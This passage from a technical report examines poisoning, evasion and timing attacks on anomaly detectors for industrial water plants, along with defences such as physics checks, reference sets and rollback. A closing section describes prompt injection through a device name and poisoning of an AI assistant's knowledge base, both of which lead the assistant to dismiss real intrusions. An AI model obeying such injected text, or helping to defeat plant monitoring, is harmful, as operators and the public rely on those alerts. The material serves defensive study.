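Random injection did the most damage, and for several detectors most of it came at the smallest injection level, 1%. At that level, LSTM-AE (a neural network that compresses and rebuilds sequences) fell from 0.881 to about 0.440, ABOD from 0.874 to about 0.305, KNN to 0.335 and LOF to 0.398. These four had been among the five best detectors on clean data and were now the four worst. PCA, SVM, HBOS and Isolation Forest stayed within 0.068 of their clean scores in every condition.

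The way the detectors work explains much of this. KNN measures the distance from a new record to the fifth-nearest training record, so five similar attack records in the training file are enough to make the next one look ordinary. PCA summarises the whole file in a few linear patterns, which a 1% addition hardly changes. Similarity-targeted injection often did less damage at low budgets, although LOF, KNN and ABOD failed later as the budget rose. The targeting was fairly crude, because attack records close to the overall average may not be close to any state the plant was in.

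Feature noise had almost no effect, which is reassuring about small random errors. The study did not test lasting or coordinated errors, such as a level sensor that reads 5% high for a month.

Isolation Forest's performance did not drop under contamination, but it missed about 42% of attack samples even on clean data. Stability alone does not show that a detector works, since one that never raised an alert would be just as stable. PCA is arguably the more cautious choice because it had the highest worst-case F1 score, although it also missed 31% of attack samples on clean data.

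An owner can use the table to make a rough choice between PCA and LSTM-AE. PCA's F1 is 0.068 lower if the archive is clean, but at least 0.328 higher if someone has added 1% of attack records at random. On those figures, PCA is the better choice once the chance of such contamination exceeds about 17%. The calculation is crude because F1 does not show the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. But it makes the choice of detector depend on how well the owner knows the archive, which the owner can investigate.

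### How far the results reach

These results come from one dataset of records taken at one-second intervals, which Ozbek and colleagues shuffled before splitting. They acknowledge that neighbouring seconds can land in different parts of the split. An injected attack record may therefore come from the same attack as a test record, a second or two apart, so the results probably overstate the harm to KNN, LOF and ABOD if the next real attack is of a new kind. The shuffle probably inflates their clean scores as well, because most normal test records have a nearly identical record in the training data. The data for LSTM-AE were split separately in time order, but the injected records came from the shuffled pool, so the model may have trained on some of the attack records later used to test it.

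Clean validation data is also a generous assumption. It rules out the threshold effect in the worked example, because every contaminated model got a cut-off chosen with correct labels. An owner whose clock error affects the whole export would not have those labels and might see larger losses. The neural detectors had a further advantage because the researchers chose their settings partly for performance under 10% similarity-targeted injection, while most of the other detectors got little or no tuning.

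The study did not optimise any of the contamination against a particular model, so its results do not show that the stable detectors can withstand a capable attacker. The smallest contamination budget, 1%, was still large for an accident, since the seven-minute clock error above would contaminate about 0.15% of a file the size of the study's. LSTM-AE's score was already close to its lowest at 1%, and the results do not show where between zero and 1% it began to fall.

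### Detectors that keep learning

The Ontario Tech detectors learned once, from a fixed file, but earlier research examined detectors that keep learning. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) analysed a simple detector that compares new data with a central point and updates that point as data arrives. They proved that an unconstrained attacker can poison it effectively, but that outside constraints, such as a limit on how much of the traffic the attacker controls, can strictly limit the attacker's gain. They tested their analysis on web traffic, which is much less regular than data from a water tank.

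The first results on plant data came from *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), which found that an autoencoder periodically retrained on new readings was resilient to poisoning for all ten of the relevant SWaT attacks. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported that poisoning often succeeded. It tested two methods of concealing seven SWaT attacks from detectors with four different sequence lengths. One method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and sequence length, and the other in 20.

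A compromised sensor reports values that differ from the true ones by too little to raise an alert, and they are added to the detector's training data. Repeated retraining gradually changes the model until readings that would once have caused an alarm are close to what it has learned as normal. The attacker in the study controlled only one sensor but had full knowledge of the model and its retraining schedule. The poisoned detector also had to raise no alarms on clean validation data, so an owner who checked only for false alarms after retraining would have found nothing wrong.

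Several features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The detector for each attack covered only three or four signals, which left fewer other readings to contradict the false one. The researchers had no access to the plant and applied the attacks to recorded data, so no controller reacted to the false values. They also found that the detectors had some natural resistance to poisoning, because many of the attacks needed more false data than the original training set contained. Supplying that much data would take so long that ordinary changes in the plant might undo the poisoning, or an operator might notice it.

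Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, supplied the plant's missing reaction to false readings by using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with working controllers. Poisoning was considerably harder there because the false readings disturbed the process itself and could shut it down too early, so the researchers had to build extra models to predict the plant's response. All four attacks they designed still succeeded. In three of them, alerts fell from 276, 73 and 133 to zero. In the fourth, the remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to give useful warning.

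The attacker's knowledge of the model mattered a great deal. In separate tests on artificial signals, false data prepared against an autoencoder failed to hide the attack from a different type of neural network in all 70 combinations tried. The false data lowered that network's error scores by a comparable amount, but not enough to avoid detection.

These experiments used small networks and are now several years old, but plant detectors still update themselves. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (2025) presents a detector that learns incrementally from more than 600 generated attack scenarios on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and a real robot-arm workstation. Outside industrial settings, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *METANOIA*, name learning malicious behaviour as one of four main problems for an intrusion detector that trains continuously. Their system carries suspicion from one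 event to later related events so that they do not pass as normal.

Another risk is that a model is retrained at the wrong time. Some systems monitor for drift and reset the model when errors rise. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of networks of connected devices, warns that poisoned data can set off a false drift alarm and cause a premature reset. An attacker could therefore make a plant discard a good model without teaching the detector anything in particular.

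### What a signature can and cannot establish

A provenance record for a training file is a history of its data. It should list the instruments, the dates, the person who exported the data, the scripts that cleaned it, and every stretch that someone deleted, with the reason. Engineers can use the record to find bad data, though they still have to look for it. For example, they can compare the dates with the security team's test calendar and find an afternoon of testing that nobody removed. If the historian's clock turns out to have been seven minutes off, the record shows which models were trained on the affected export.

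A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing a single reading changes the hash, so an owner who keeps the original hash somewhere safe can tell whether the file has changed. A digital signature also identifies the signer, because only the holder of a secret key could have produced it. Both methods can detect edits to the historian's old records made after the file was hashed or signed.

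The stuck level sensor introduced its error at the instrument, and in the attacks that Kravchik and colleagues studied, the false reading also enters before the data reaches the controller. The controller then signs the wrong level, the historian validates the signature, and the training server verifies the hash of the export. All of these checks pass because none of them compares the reading with the actual water level.

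Signing readings inside the sensor would remove the cable as a point of attack, but the attacker in those studies could also replace the sensor, reprogram it or influence it from outside. For example, someone could warm a temperature probe by hand, and the sensor would sign the misleading reading. A second sensor helps with faults, but Kravchik and colleagues note that it often has the same location, protection and supplier as the first, so someone who can reach one can probably reach both. A source that fails in different ways, such as a flow meter on another pipe or a technician's manual measurement, gives better evidence that a reading is true.

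The data from the forgotten afternoon also passes these checks, since the export is authentic. Owners should still sign data as close to the instrument as they can, because they then no longer have to suspect an edit at any step the signature covers.

### Why the file cannot vouch for itself

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) shows that no program can be guaranteed to detect poisoning by inspecting the training file. An attacker who can write anything in the unprotected data can produce a file identical to one that a different plant could have produced without tampering. A program must give the same result for identical files, so any program that passes some clean files must also pass some poisoned ones. The paper is about designing controllers from data, but this part of its argument applies to any test that examines only the file.

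Inspection is still useful despite the proof, since many real poisonings and most accidents will be imperfect. But the proof means that a guarantee requires some knowledge from outside the file, and the paper's example is a sufficiently long interval without attacks. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), on machine learning in general, reports that earlier defences lacked a guaranteed detection rate with a practical running time, so organisations could not quantify their risk. It offers a method to fill that gap. Such a guarantee must still rest on assumptions about the attack, and a plant owner would need to check whether they hold for tanks and pumps.

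Physical laws are one source of outside knowledge, because they relate a tank's level to its flows regardless of what the archive contains. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) uses such relations to check training data for water plants that train a shared model. The check can reject only data that contradicts a relation between quantities the plant measures. On WADI, a water-distribution test plant where much of the consumer demand has no meter, the software found no reliable balance between inflow and outflow, and the relations it did find covered 3 of 14 attacks. An attacker who had to obey the relations did substantially less damage, so even a partial check is useful. Its coverage depends on the plant's meters, and an owner can estimate it from the instrument list before buying any software.

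### Quarantine and a protected reference set

Quarantine means holding new data back before the model trains on it. A month's delay gives incident reports, maintenance logs and calibration results time to arrive. If a technician finds a stuck sensor on the 20th, the engineer can remove the affected days before the model learns from them. The drawback is that the model never reflects the plant's most recent month of operation.

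The alert-free filter in the Kravchik studies was a weak form of quarantine, and the poisoned data got through it. A better check would compare each new batch with both the previous batch and a fixed starting point. If a sensor's typical reading moves by half a percentage point a week, no single week looks odd, but after 20 weeks it has moved by ten points. A person then has to find out whether the plant has changed or someone has been manipulating the training data.

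The fixed starting point can be a protected reference set of records from a period when people had independent reasons to believe the plant was healthy, such as just after technicians calibrated the instruments. The owner never uses this set for training and stores it where neither the retraining software nor most of the staff can change it. The set is the nearest practical equivalent of the attack-free interval in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*.

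The reference set should also contain attacks, or careful simulations of them. Normal records alone would have missed the poisoning in the Kravchik studies, because the method was designed to cause no alerts on clean data. Suppose the alert cut-off is 3 and a forged level reading's score falls from 8 to 4 after retraining. The detector still raises an alert, so a pass-or-fail test would find no problem, but the drop is a good reason to stop the update and check what the model has just learned.

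A reference set can reveal damage only to the kinds of detection it covers, and it becomes outdated as the plant changes. When a new pump is installed, someone has to add records that include it, as carefully as when the set was first built. The set also needs to be protected against unauthorized reading as well as unauthorized changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operational data gathered in one place can help an attacker plan a more targeted effect on the plant.

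### Contamination tests, sturdier detectors and rollback

An owner can find out how sensitive a detector is to contaminated training data by deliberately contaminating a copy of that data. As in the Ontario Tech study, whose code is public, the owner adds known attack records, retrains the detector away from the live system, and measures the change in missed attacks and false alarms. The owner's test should include contamination levels well below 1%, because accidental contamination is likely to be that low. Some runs should also contaminate the data used to set the detection threshold, which the study did not do. The results show how much damage a given amount of contamination would cause, but not whether the real archive contains any.

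Such a test may well lead to a different detector, or to different settings for the same one. In the SWaT experiments, Kravchik and colleagues found that lowering the detection threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 made many of the poisoning attempts fail, and that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without false positives. A plant whose operation varies more than SWaT's did in one week may not be able to set the threshold that low without false positives. Longer input sequences also made poisoning harder, but they slightly lowered the average F1 score, from 0.846 with single records to between 0.824 and 0.831.

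Running two detectors side by side, with an alert if either one raises an alarm, made poisoning even harder. On artificial signals, a moderate attack took 12 poisoned stretches of data against the pair, compared with 5 and 3 against the two detectors alone. A slightly larger attack took 62, compared with 8 and 5, but the poisoning still succeeded. Those two detectors differed only in sequence length. A pair that works on different principles, such as PCA and LSTM-AE, might be harder to poison, but it would also combine the false alarms of both.

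Rollback is the last resort when someone discovers that the training data was bad. The owner restores an earlier model and its cut-off, and keeps the matching training file so that an engineer can delete the bad records and retrain. Saved versions matter most for models that learn a little at a time, because there is usually no simple way to remove the effect of one week's data from such a model.

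It is hard to know how far back to go when restoring a saved model. If a sensor's readings have been falsified slightly more each week since March, last month's model is also poisoned, and restoring it achieves little. The provenance record may show when the sensor was replaced, and running each saved version on the reference set may show when the scores for forged readings began to fall. The version from before March is then the one to restore, though its training data won't cover any equipment the plant has installed since.

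## Live inputs and model behaviour

Even with clean training records, a detector can miss an attack if someone has falsified the live readings or altered the detector, or if the plant has changed since training. An analyst in the control room may be unable to tell which of these has happened, because each can leave the screen looking normal while a tank is about to overflow.

### Four problems with the same symptoms

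*Input threats*, guidance from the web security non-profit OWASP, describes evasion as crafting live inputs to mislead a model that behaves correctly on normal data. In replay, a simple form of evasion, the attacker records readings while the plant is running normally and later sends them in place of the current ones. This requires no knowledge of the detector.

Drift, the growing mismatch between a model and its plant, can set in within days. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) describes a clear case in the SWaT dataset. During the four attack days, one water-conductivity sensor's readings soon left their range from the seven normal days, even after the researchers removed every record of an attack. They therefore built their detector only on flows, levels, pumps and valves, which had changed much less.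 This avoids many false alarms, but the detector can detect a chemical attack only through its effect on pumps and water.

The readings can all be accurate even if the model file or an update has been altered. Someone with access to the detector's server could change the model's parameters, restore an older version, or raise the alert threshold.

Suppose the raw-water tank is close to overflowing and the detector has raised no alert. The table shows what would point to each cause.

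| Cause | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The current readings are false | A manual measurement disagrees with the screen, or the controller and the detector hold different values for one sensor |
| Replay | The current readings are old | A manual measurement disagrees with the screen, and the readings match an earlier stretch of the historian down to the random noise |
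| Drift | The model is out of date | A manual measurement agrees with the screen, and the model's errors have grown since some change in the plant |
| Altered model or settings | The running detector is not the approved one | A stored copy of the approved detector gives the same readings a different score |

Two tests can identify most causes of unusual detector behaviour. An engineer first runs the last hour's readings through a stored copy of the detector. If the copy gives a different score, the running detector has changed. If the scores match, a technician measures the tank. A measurement that agrees with the screen suggests drift or an operating state missing from the training data. If it disagrees, the reading is false, and the analyst still has to determine whether an attacker or a broken sensor is responsible. A stuck sensor often reports one unchanging value, whereas replayed readings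 contain normal small fluctuations, but a careful attacker could imitate either pattern.

The first test works only if the owner knows which model version produced each score. OWASP recommends logging the model version with each output and recording every update and rollback. An investigation could not proceed without these records.

### Why false readings differ from altered images

Much of the research on evasion has used images. The attacker changes many pixels so slightly that a person still sees a panda, but the model classifies the image as a gibbon. Someone attacking an industrial plant has less reason to keep the changes small, because an operator cannot tell by eye whether a level of 61% should have been 58%. The attacker is limited more by which readings they can change, since taking over a level sensor gives no control over the flow meter on the next pipe.

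An attacker who controls only some of the sensors has to keep the false readings consistent with the true ones to avoid detection. Zizzo and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a tank's level change rapidly. An attacker who controls the level sensor might keep reporting the original level, but this still raises an alarm because the flow and valve readings no longer fit a steady level. If the attack involves switching on a pump and the attacker cannot hide that, every false reading has to be one that could occur with the pump running.

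False readings must also be consistent with the false readings before them. Many detectors forecast the next reading from recent ones, so each false value changes the forecast that the next false value has to match. The attacker cannot correct an earlier value and has little time to prepare the next. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* that each value must be ready before the next sample, and their test plant produced a sample every second.

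The attacker is also constrained if the controller receives the same false level as the detector, because the controller acts on it and may close the valve that the attacker wanted open. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study that imposed this restriction and found no effective attack, even for an attacker who knew the detector and the future state of the plant. Their own attacker, like the one in the Erba study, avoids the restriction by changing only the data on its way to the monitoring system. An owner can therefore make evasion harder, at little cost, by comparing the value the controller used with the value the detector received, although one negative result is weak evidence that this would stop every attacker.

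### Concealment on two water test plants

Both studies are several years old and tested attacks on small neural networks of that time. They are still useful because they measured how much of a plant an attacker has to control.

Zizzo and colleagues trained a network on recorded SWaT data to predict each next reading. It raised an alert when any variable's prediction errors added up to more than a threshold within ten time steps. They then tried to hide the dataset's real attacks by changing as few variables as possible. They counted 34 attacks instead of 36 because two pairs had run back to back.

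| | Sensors only | Sensors and equipment states |
|---|---|---|
| Variables monitored | 12 | 26 |
| Attacks detected before concealment | 24 | 29 |
| Detected attacks then hidden | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of variables falsified | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Hidden attacks that also fooled a retrained detector | 18 | 15 |

Replay did much worse. With equipment states included, it required control of 10.26 variables on average and still failed to hide six attacks. Attacks that disturbed more of the plant were harder to hide. When the detector monitored only sensors, hiding an attack that raised alerts on six or more of them required falsifying 5.63 sensors on average, compared with 1.4 for other attacks.

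In one case, the attack drained a tank and the detector raised alerts on four sensors. Falsifying the reading from one of them, a level sensor, stopped all four alerts. The false level changed the model's forecasts for the other three, so their true readings no longer looked abnormal. An analyst who checked one of those flow meters by hand would have found it accurate and might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

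The attacker in this study had complete knowledge of the detector and an almost perfect model of the plant. The only thing missing was the random noise in each sensor, which caused all three failures. Few real intruders would know so much, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

Erba and colleagues attacked a different kind of detector, an autoencoder that reconstructs the current readings and scores the error. They varied how much the attacker knew and could reach. The table gives the detector's recall when monitoring 82 variables in recorded data from WADI, the water-distribution test plant.

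| How the attacker hides the attack | Control of all 82 variables | Control of one controller's sensors |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay of old readings | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| False values chosen with full knowledge of the detector | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| False values from a model of normal operation, without knowledge of the detector | 0.31 | 0.36 |

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could reduce its recall to 0.12 by altering four variables. An attacker without that knowledge who could alter every variable needed only about 16 hours of recorded normal operation to reduce recall to 0.24. Keeping the detector's design secret therefore helps, but not nearly enough to rely on.

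Other papers cite the study for its finding that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the variables. That figure comes from the study's other dataset, a simulated water network with 43 variables, where replaying fewer than 40 of them raised more alarms on average than no concealment. On WADI, replaying three or more well-chosen variables reduced recall. Even on the simulated network, replaying the sensors of one controller cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36. The choice of sensors evidently matters as much as the number, so an owner should not rely on replay to raise alarms.

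Erba and colleagues also ran a live trial on the physical WADI plant. They manipulated its actuators five times, and the detector caught four of the manipulations. When they repeated the manipulations and hid them behind false sensor values, it caught none. The water and actuators were real, but the researchers simulated the falsification of the sensor values, and the attacker could change all 62 monitored variables. The trial shows that an attacker can calculate the false values fast enough on a running plant. The evidence on attackers who control only a few sensors still comes from recordings and simulation. The detector also raised two false alarms of ten minutes each in seven undisturbed hours, or about seven a day.

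### A check from the physics of a tank

The drained tank in SWaT shows a weakness of learned forecasts, which is that a false input can shift what the model expects from every other sensor. A physical law does not shift in this way. Take a tank with straight sides and a floor area of 10 square metres. Its meters report 20 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 15 flowing out. The level must then rise at

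(20 − 15) / 10 = 0.5 metres an hour

If the level sensor shows no change, at least one of the three readings is wrong, or water is leaving by a route without a meter. That mismatch is suspicious even if a learned detector gives the flat reading a low anomaly score.

Real instruments have errors, so the check needs a tolerance. Suppose each flow meter is accurate to 2%. The net inflow could then be from 4.3 to 5.7 cubic metres an hour, and the level should rise by 0.43 to 0.57 metres an hour. If the level sensor is accurate to 2 centimetres, two of its readings can differ by up to 4 centimetres through error alone. At the slowest rate, the level rises 4 centimetres in just under six minutes, so a reading that stays flat for longer should raise an alarm.

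| Reported inflow (m³/h) | Reported outflow (m³/h) | Reported change in level | Result | What may be happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | None | Alarm | False or stuck level reading, faulty flow meter, leak or overflow |
| 15 | 15 | None | No alarm | Inflow and level both false |
| 20 | 15 | 0.43 m/h | No alarm | Normal operation, or a false level that hides up to 14 cm of water an hour |

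The second row shows the most serious failure. An attacker who can falsify one flow meter as well as the level sensor can make the readings balance exactly while the tank overflows. Replaying all three readings from a quiet hour has the same effect. In the third row, a patient attacker stays within the tolerance. The true rise could be as much as 0.57 metres an hour, so after ten hours the true level could be 1.4 metres above the reported one. In the first row, the alarm is correct but gives little information about the cause. For example, if the tank is already overflowing, the flat level reading is true.

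Independent sensors make the second row harder to achieve. If the water that leaves this tank enters another one, the second tank's level has to agree with the outflow. The inlet pump's power draw gives a rough measure of the inflow, and the plant may already record it on a separate electrical system. The attacker has to falsify each extra measurement consistently with the rest, but this only adds difficulty if the measurement travels by another route. More sensors also mean more faults and false alarms, so they should go first to tanks where an overflow would be dangerous.

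Such equations cannot replace a learned detector, because they cover only quantities that the plant measures. A learned detector can pick up regularities that nobody has written down, such as how long a particular valve usually takes to close. If the plant runs both, an attacker has to pass two different tests with the same false readings.

### Phantom states in network traffic

Detectors that monitor network messages face another kind of attack, because the attacker often sends some of the messages. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, October 2026) describes an attack that changes only the timing of messages. Many detectors divide traffic into fixed windows, two seconds long in this study, and compute statistics such as the number of messages in each. Delaying a message from 1.9 to 2.1 seconds moves it from the first window to the second, which changes the statistics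 for both even though the message itself is the same. Ennaji et al. call the resulting false picture a phantom state.

The tests used two sets of recorded traffic from industrial and connected-device test networks, with three common types of classifier. The attacker never queried the detector and needed no recording of the victim's normal traffic. The table shows the share of previously detected attack windows that escaped detection when message timing could change by up to one second.

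| Attack traffic | Share that escaped, across the three classifiers |
|---|---|
| Slow denial of service from many sources (DataSense dataset) | 85–96% |
| Slow denial of service from one source (DataSense) | 79–91% |
| Ransomware (ToN-IoT dataset) | 6–41% |
| Backdoor (ToN-IoT) | 17–23% |
| Denial of service, scanning and password attacks (ToN-IoT) | 0–1.4% |

The attack works when a connection spans several windows and has messages close to the window edges. In sparse traffic it can also empty a window, which leaves the detector with no record to classify. Ennaji and colleagues count this as an escape, so part of the success on slow attacks involves no classification error. The result is much the same for the owner, since no alert appears in either case.

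Larger timing shifts are easier to detect. On the backdoor traffic, a monitor that compared observed with expected message times missed 92% of the altered traffic when shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, and 34% when they were limited to one second. Retraining the classifier may not help, because the distortion arises earlier, when software sorts the messages into windows. Although the study did not test this, an owner could compute the same statistics over a second set of windows that starts one second later, so that a message near the edge of a window in one set falls in the middle of a window in the other.

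The experiment shows that a detector can be wrong about traffic in which every message is genuine and unaltered. The classifiers' inputs were five traffic statistics, with no process measurements, so the term "phantom state" overstates the result by suggesting a false picture of tanks and pumps. Nothing ran on a live plant, and attacks on the relative timing of several sensors were left to future work.

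### Attacks and defences on ordinary networks

The statistics that describe network traffic must be consistent with one another. For example, a connection with only one message cannot have an average gap of ten seconds between messages. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) reviews earlier attacks and criticises many studies for changing such statistics directly without explaining how they keep them consistent. A high success rate may then describe traffic that nobody could send. In the phantom-state study, two comparison attacks changed the statistics directly, and roughly 44% to 67% of the windows they altered were arithmetically impossible. The share was 3% to 15% for the timing attack on backdoor traffic, but on some of the DataSense traffic the timing attack's share was as high as that of the comparison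 attacks.

Papers on defences need equally careful reading. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) proposes adding small random changes to the traffic statistics when someone seems to be probing the detector, to mislead the prober. The defence was tested against three kinds of attack on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of ordinary network traffic.

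| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Recall without defence | Recall with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Inputs prepared on a substitute model | 25.5% | 61.5% | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Search for the decision boundary (100 records) | 17.0% | 90.0% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The paper presents the rise in accuracy as success. But recall fell in all three cases, so the defended detector missed more attacks than the undefended one. About 11% of the 1,314,720 records were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alert would have had an accuracy of 89.1%, the same as the defended detector in the quiet probing case. For an owner who buys a detector to find intruders, these results are an argument against the defence. They may look different for a tool with too many false alarms, but even then a detector with a recall of 0.03 is of little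 use, because it misses 97% of attacks.

### Testing against a stated attacker

An adversarial test result means little without a description of the attacker. The description should cover which readings the attacker can see and change, whether the false values also reach the controller, how much the attacker knows about the detector, and whether the attacker can try inputs on it first. In the WADI results, recall with control of the same sensors was 0.64, 0.36 or 0.12 depending only on the attacker's knowledge and method, so a supplier could truthfully report any of the three figures.

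Even when owners keep a detector secret, it seems safer to test it against an attacker who knows it and to treat secrecy as extra protection. In the SWaT experiments, Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector of the same design on the same kind of data, and more than half of the concealed attacks also evaded it. OWASP suggests limiting how often anyone can query a model, and calculates that at one query a minute, an attack needing 10,000 queries takes about a week. But it notes that the limit may be impractical for security monitoring that has to analyse all traffic. A query limit also would not stop attacks like the phantom state, which need no queries.

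OWASP also lists training on attack examples as a defence. This suits classifiers, which learn from labelled attacks. Erba and colleagues argue that it does not apply to a detector that learns only normal operation, because such a detector has no attack category to put the examples in.

Generated attack patterns address a shortage of test cases. Umer and colleagues started from the 36 SWaT attacks and used software to find equipment states and flows that occurred together in the attack data. This produced 835,020 candidate patterns, but 717,060 of them also described normal operation, which left 117,960. Of those, 2.6% turned up in the plant's normal records. The researchers then launched 24 randomly chosen patterns on the physical SWaT plant. Nineteen had a real effect, such as a tank filling towards overflow or a pump adding chemicals to still water. Two had no visible effect, and the other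 three described a state the plant was already in.

Nineteen out of 24 is 79%, but with so few trials the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. An owner who used the whole set would therefore have to expect thousands of harmless patterns, and a detector that raises no alarm on those is working correctly. The patterns also reduce each device to two states, such as open or closed, so they don't include slow falsification of a level by a few centimetres an hour. They are useful for checking how much of the plant a detector covers, but they provide little evidence about evasion because none of them is designed to avoid detection.

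### Checks on the model and its surroundings

Signing model files guards against changes after approval, but the signature should cover everything that affects the score, not just the model. If the alert threshold is in a separate settings file that isn't signed, someone can raise it from 3 to 8 without invalidating the signature. The same applies to the table that identifies which column holds the inlet flow. An old version with a known weakness also has a valid signature, so the server should check the version number too.

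The server usually checks a signature only when it loads the file, so it would miss a later change in memory. A simple additional check is to send the running detector a fixed set of readings each day and compare its scores with stored scores from the same readings. Any difference means that something in the chain has changed.

Drift monitoring tracks whether current data and scores still resemble those from the time of approval. It should flag too few alerts as well as too many, since a detector that produces few alerts may have stopped working. The cause of drift can be hard to identify. A gradual rise in the level sensor's average, for example, may come from a new setpoint, a sensor losing its calibration, or a slow attack. The tank equation can help narrow down the cause. If the learned model's errors grow while the flows and level still balance, a change in the process is the more likely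 explanation. If the errors grow and the flows and level no longer balance, someone should inspect the instruments before anyone retrains the model, because retraining would include the fault in the model's baseline for normal operation.

Some attacks in the SWaT recordings disturbed the plant long after they ended, but the dataset labels this recovery period as normal. Zizzo and colleagues found that these records raised the thresholds, so for their main experiment they used only stretches that began at least ten minutes after an attack. Owners who set or adjust thresholds after an incident must also decide whether to include data from the recovery period.

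A hardware-in-the-loop trial connects real controllers to a simulated process. Its main advantage over recorded data is that the simulated plant reacts. When a tester falsifies the level, the controller opens or closes the valve, and the simulated tank fills or drains. Testers can also let an attack run to the end. On the physical SWaT plant, Umer and colleagues kept each trial to between two and seven minutes, partly to avoid serious damage, but slow attacks need hours. The results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Sensor noise caused the three failed concealments in SWaT, so a simulator with unrealistically clean signals would make evasion look easier than it is. It might also make the detector's false-alarm rate look better.

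These results apply to the plant as it was on the day of the test. Suppose a contractor adds an unmetered pipe that takes 5 cubic metres an hour from the tank. The meters still read 20 in and 15 out, but the level is now truly flat, so the physical check raises an alarm all day. If someone retrains a learned detector to stop such alarms, it may then miss events it should detect. Revalidation means repeating the relevant tests after such a change. Sensible triggers include new equipment, a replaced or recalibrated sensor, a changed controller program, a new setpoint and any update to the detector. Owners will not keep repeating every test after every change, so it helps to record in advance which tests depend on which equipment.

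### Attackers who adapt

All this testing uses known attacks, but a real attacker may study the detector and try something else. The live WADI trial shows why this matters. The detector first caught four of five manipulations, and an owner who stopped testing there would have recorded a decent result. When the readings were adjusted to conceal the same manipulations, the detector missed them all. OWASP also warns that attacks often change to evade known detection methods, including tools built to spot crafted inputs.

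It helps to let testers adapt their attacks, as real attackers do. They should have the detector, its threshold and enough time to search for manipulated readings that it accepts. Any they find show that the detector can be evaded. If they find none, the owner knows only that these testers failed in the time they had, which is weaker evidence but still much better than a pass on a fixed list of tests.

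The stronger answer is to make some claims that hold whatever method the attacker chooses. In the tank example, an attacker who can falsify the level but neither flow meter has to report a rise of at least 0.43 metres an hour, while the true rise is at most 0.57 metres an hour. The false readings can therefore hide at most about 14 centimetres of water an hour, plus the small error of the level sensor. If a technician measures the tank by hand every eight hours, the hidden error stays below about 1.2 metres. The owner can leave that much room below the overflow or have the tank measured more often.

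This bound rests on assumptions that an owner can check: the meters are accurate to 2%, no water enters or leaves unmetered, and someone who controls the level sensor cannot reach the flow meters. The last assumption depends on network protection, so evidence of that protection is also evidence about the detector. If a contractor later connects all three instruments to the same controller, the bound no longer holds, even though the model and the equation have not changed.

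## AI-generated alerts, summaries and explanations

The AI-generated text an analyst reads about an event can be false even when the detector scored the event correctly. Detector tests check only the score, so they provide no evidence about the accuracy of text such as the note about the raw-water tank, which attributed the event to the level sensor and reported no sign of intrusion.

### Four ways for the text to go wrong

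A language model can fabricate details even when no attacker has interfered with it. It builds sentences from words that are likely to follow one another, and a likely sentence may not match any record. For example, after an alert that an inlet valve closed unexpectedly, the assistant might explain that a technician shut it at 14:10 for maintenance, when the maintenance log has no such entry.

Prompt injection manipulates a model through text that the model was only meant to analyse. Suppose an intruder connects a laptop to the control network and gives it a device name claiming that the site engineer has approved it. The network detector correctly raises an alert about an unknown device, but the assistant reads the name along with the rest of the alert and rates the laptop as routine.

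An attacker can mislead an assistant by poisoning its knowledge base, the store of documents or past cases that it searches before it answers. Suppose the knowledge base includes last year's tampering with a chlorine pump, and someone has changed the label on that case from "attack" to "sensor fault". When similar readings appear this year, the assistant finds the old case and reports a failed sensor.

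An explanation can also give the wrong reason for a model's decision. Suppose an AI assistant rates an alert as critical and cites a command that changed a setpoint. An engineer deletes the command from the record and runs the assistant again, but the rating is still critical because it depended on the time of night. The rating may well be right, but an analyst who relied on the explanation would investigate a command that had no effect on it.

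These problems differ in the access an attacker needs. Poisoning the knowledge base requires write access to it, whereas anyone who can get text into a log can attempt an injection. Fabrication and misleading explanations happen without an attacker.

### True citations and wrong conclusions

Requiring the assistant to link every statement to a source record is an obvious check against fabrication. Ordinary software can then confirm that the record exists, and an analyst can open it. The invented maintenance visit would fail this check immediately.

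An AI tool's source links can be accurate even when its conclusion is wrong. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the network of a large cloud company and had language models decide which alerts an analyst should see. The models had to cite the events they relied on for each answer. In one experiment, earlier software had detected 39 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to 3.3, but it also left 12 of the 39 attacks without any alert. A smaller Gemini model left 17. Every cited event was in the evidence, so checking the links would not have caught the answers that closed alerts on real attacks.

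A link from a sentence to a source record shows only that the record exists. Someone still has to judge whether the record supports the sentence, and the links don't lead to records that the assistant left out. A statement that something is absent, such as "There is no sign of intrusion", is even harder to check because it reports the result of a search and has no source record to link to.

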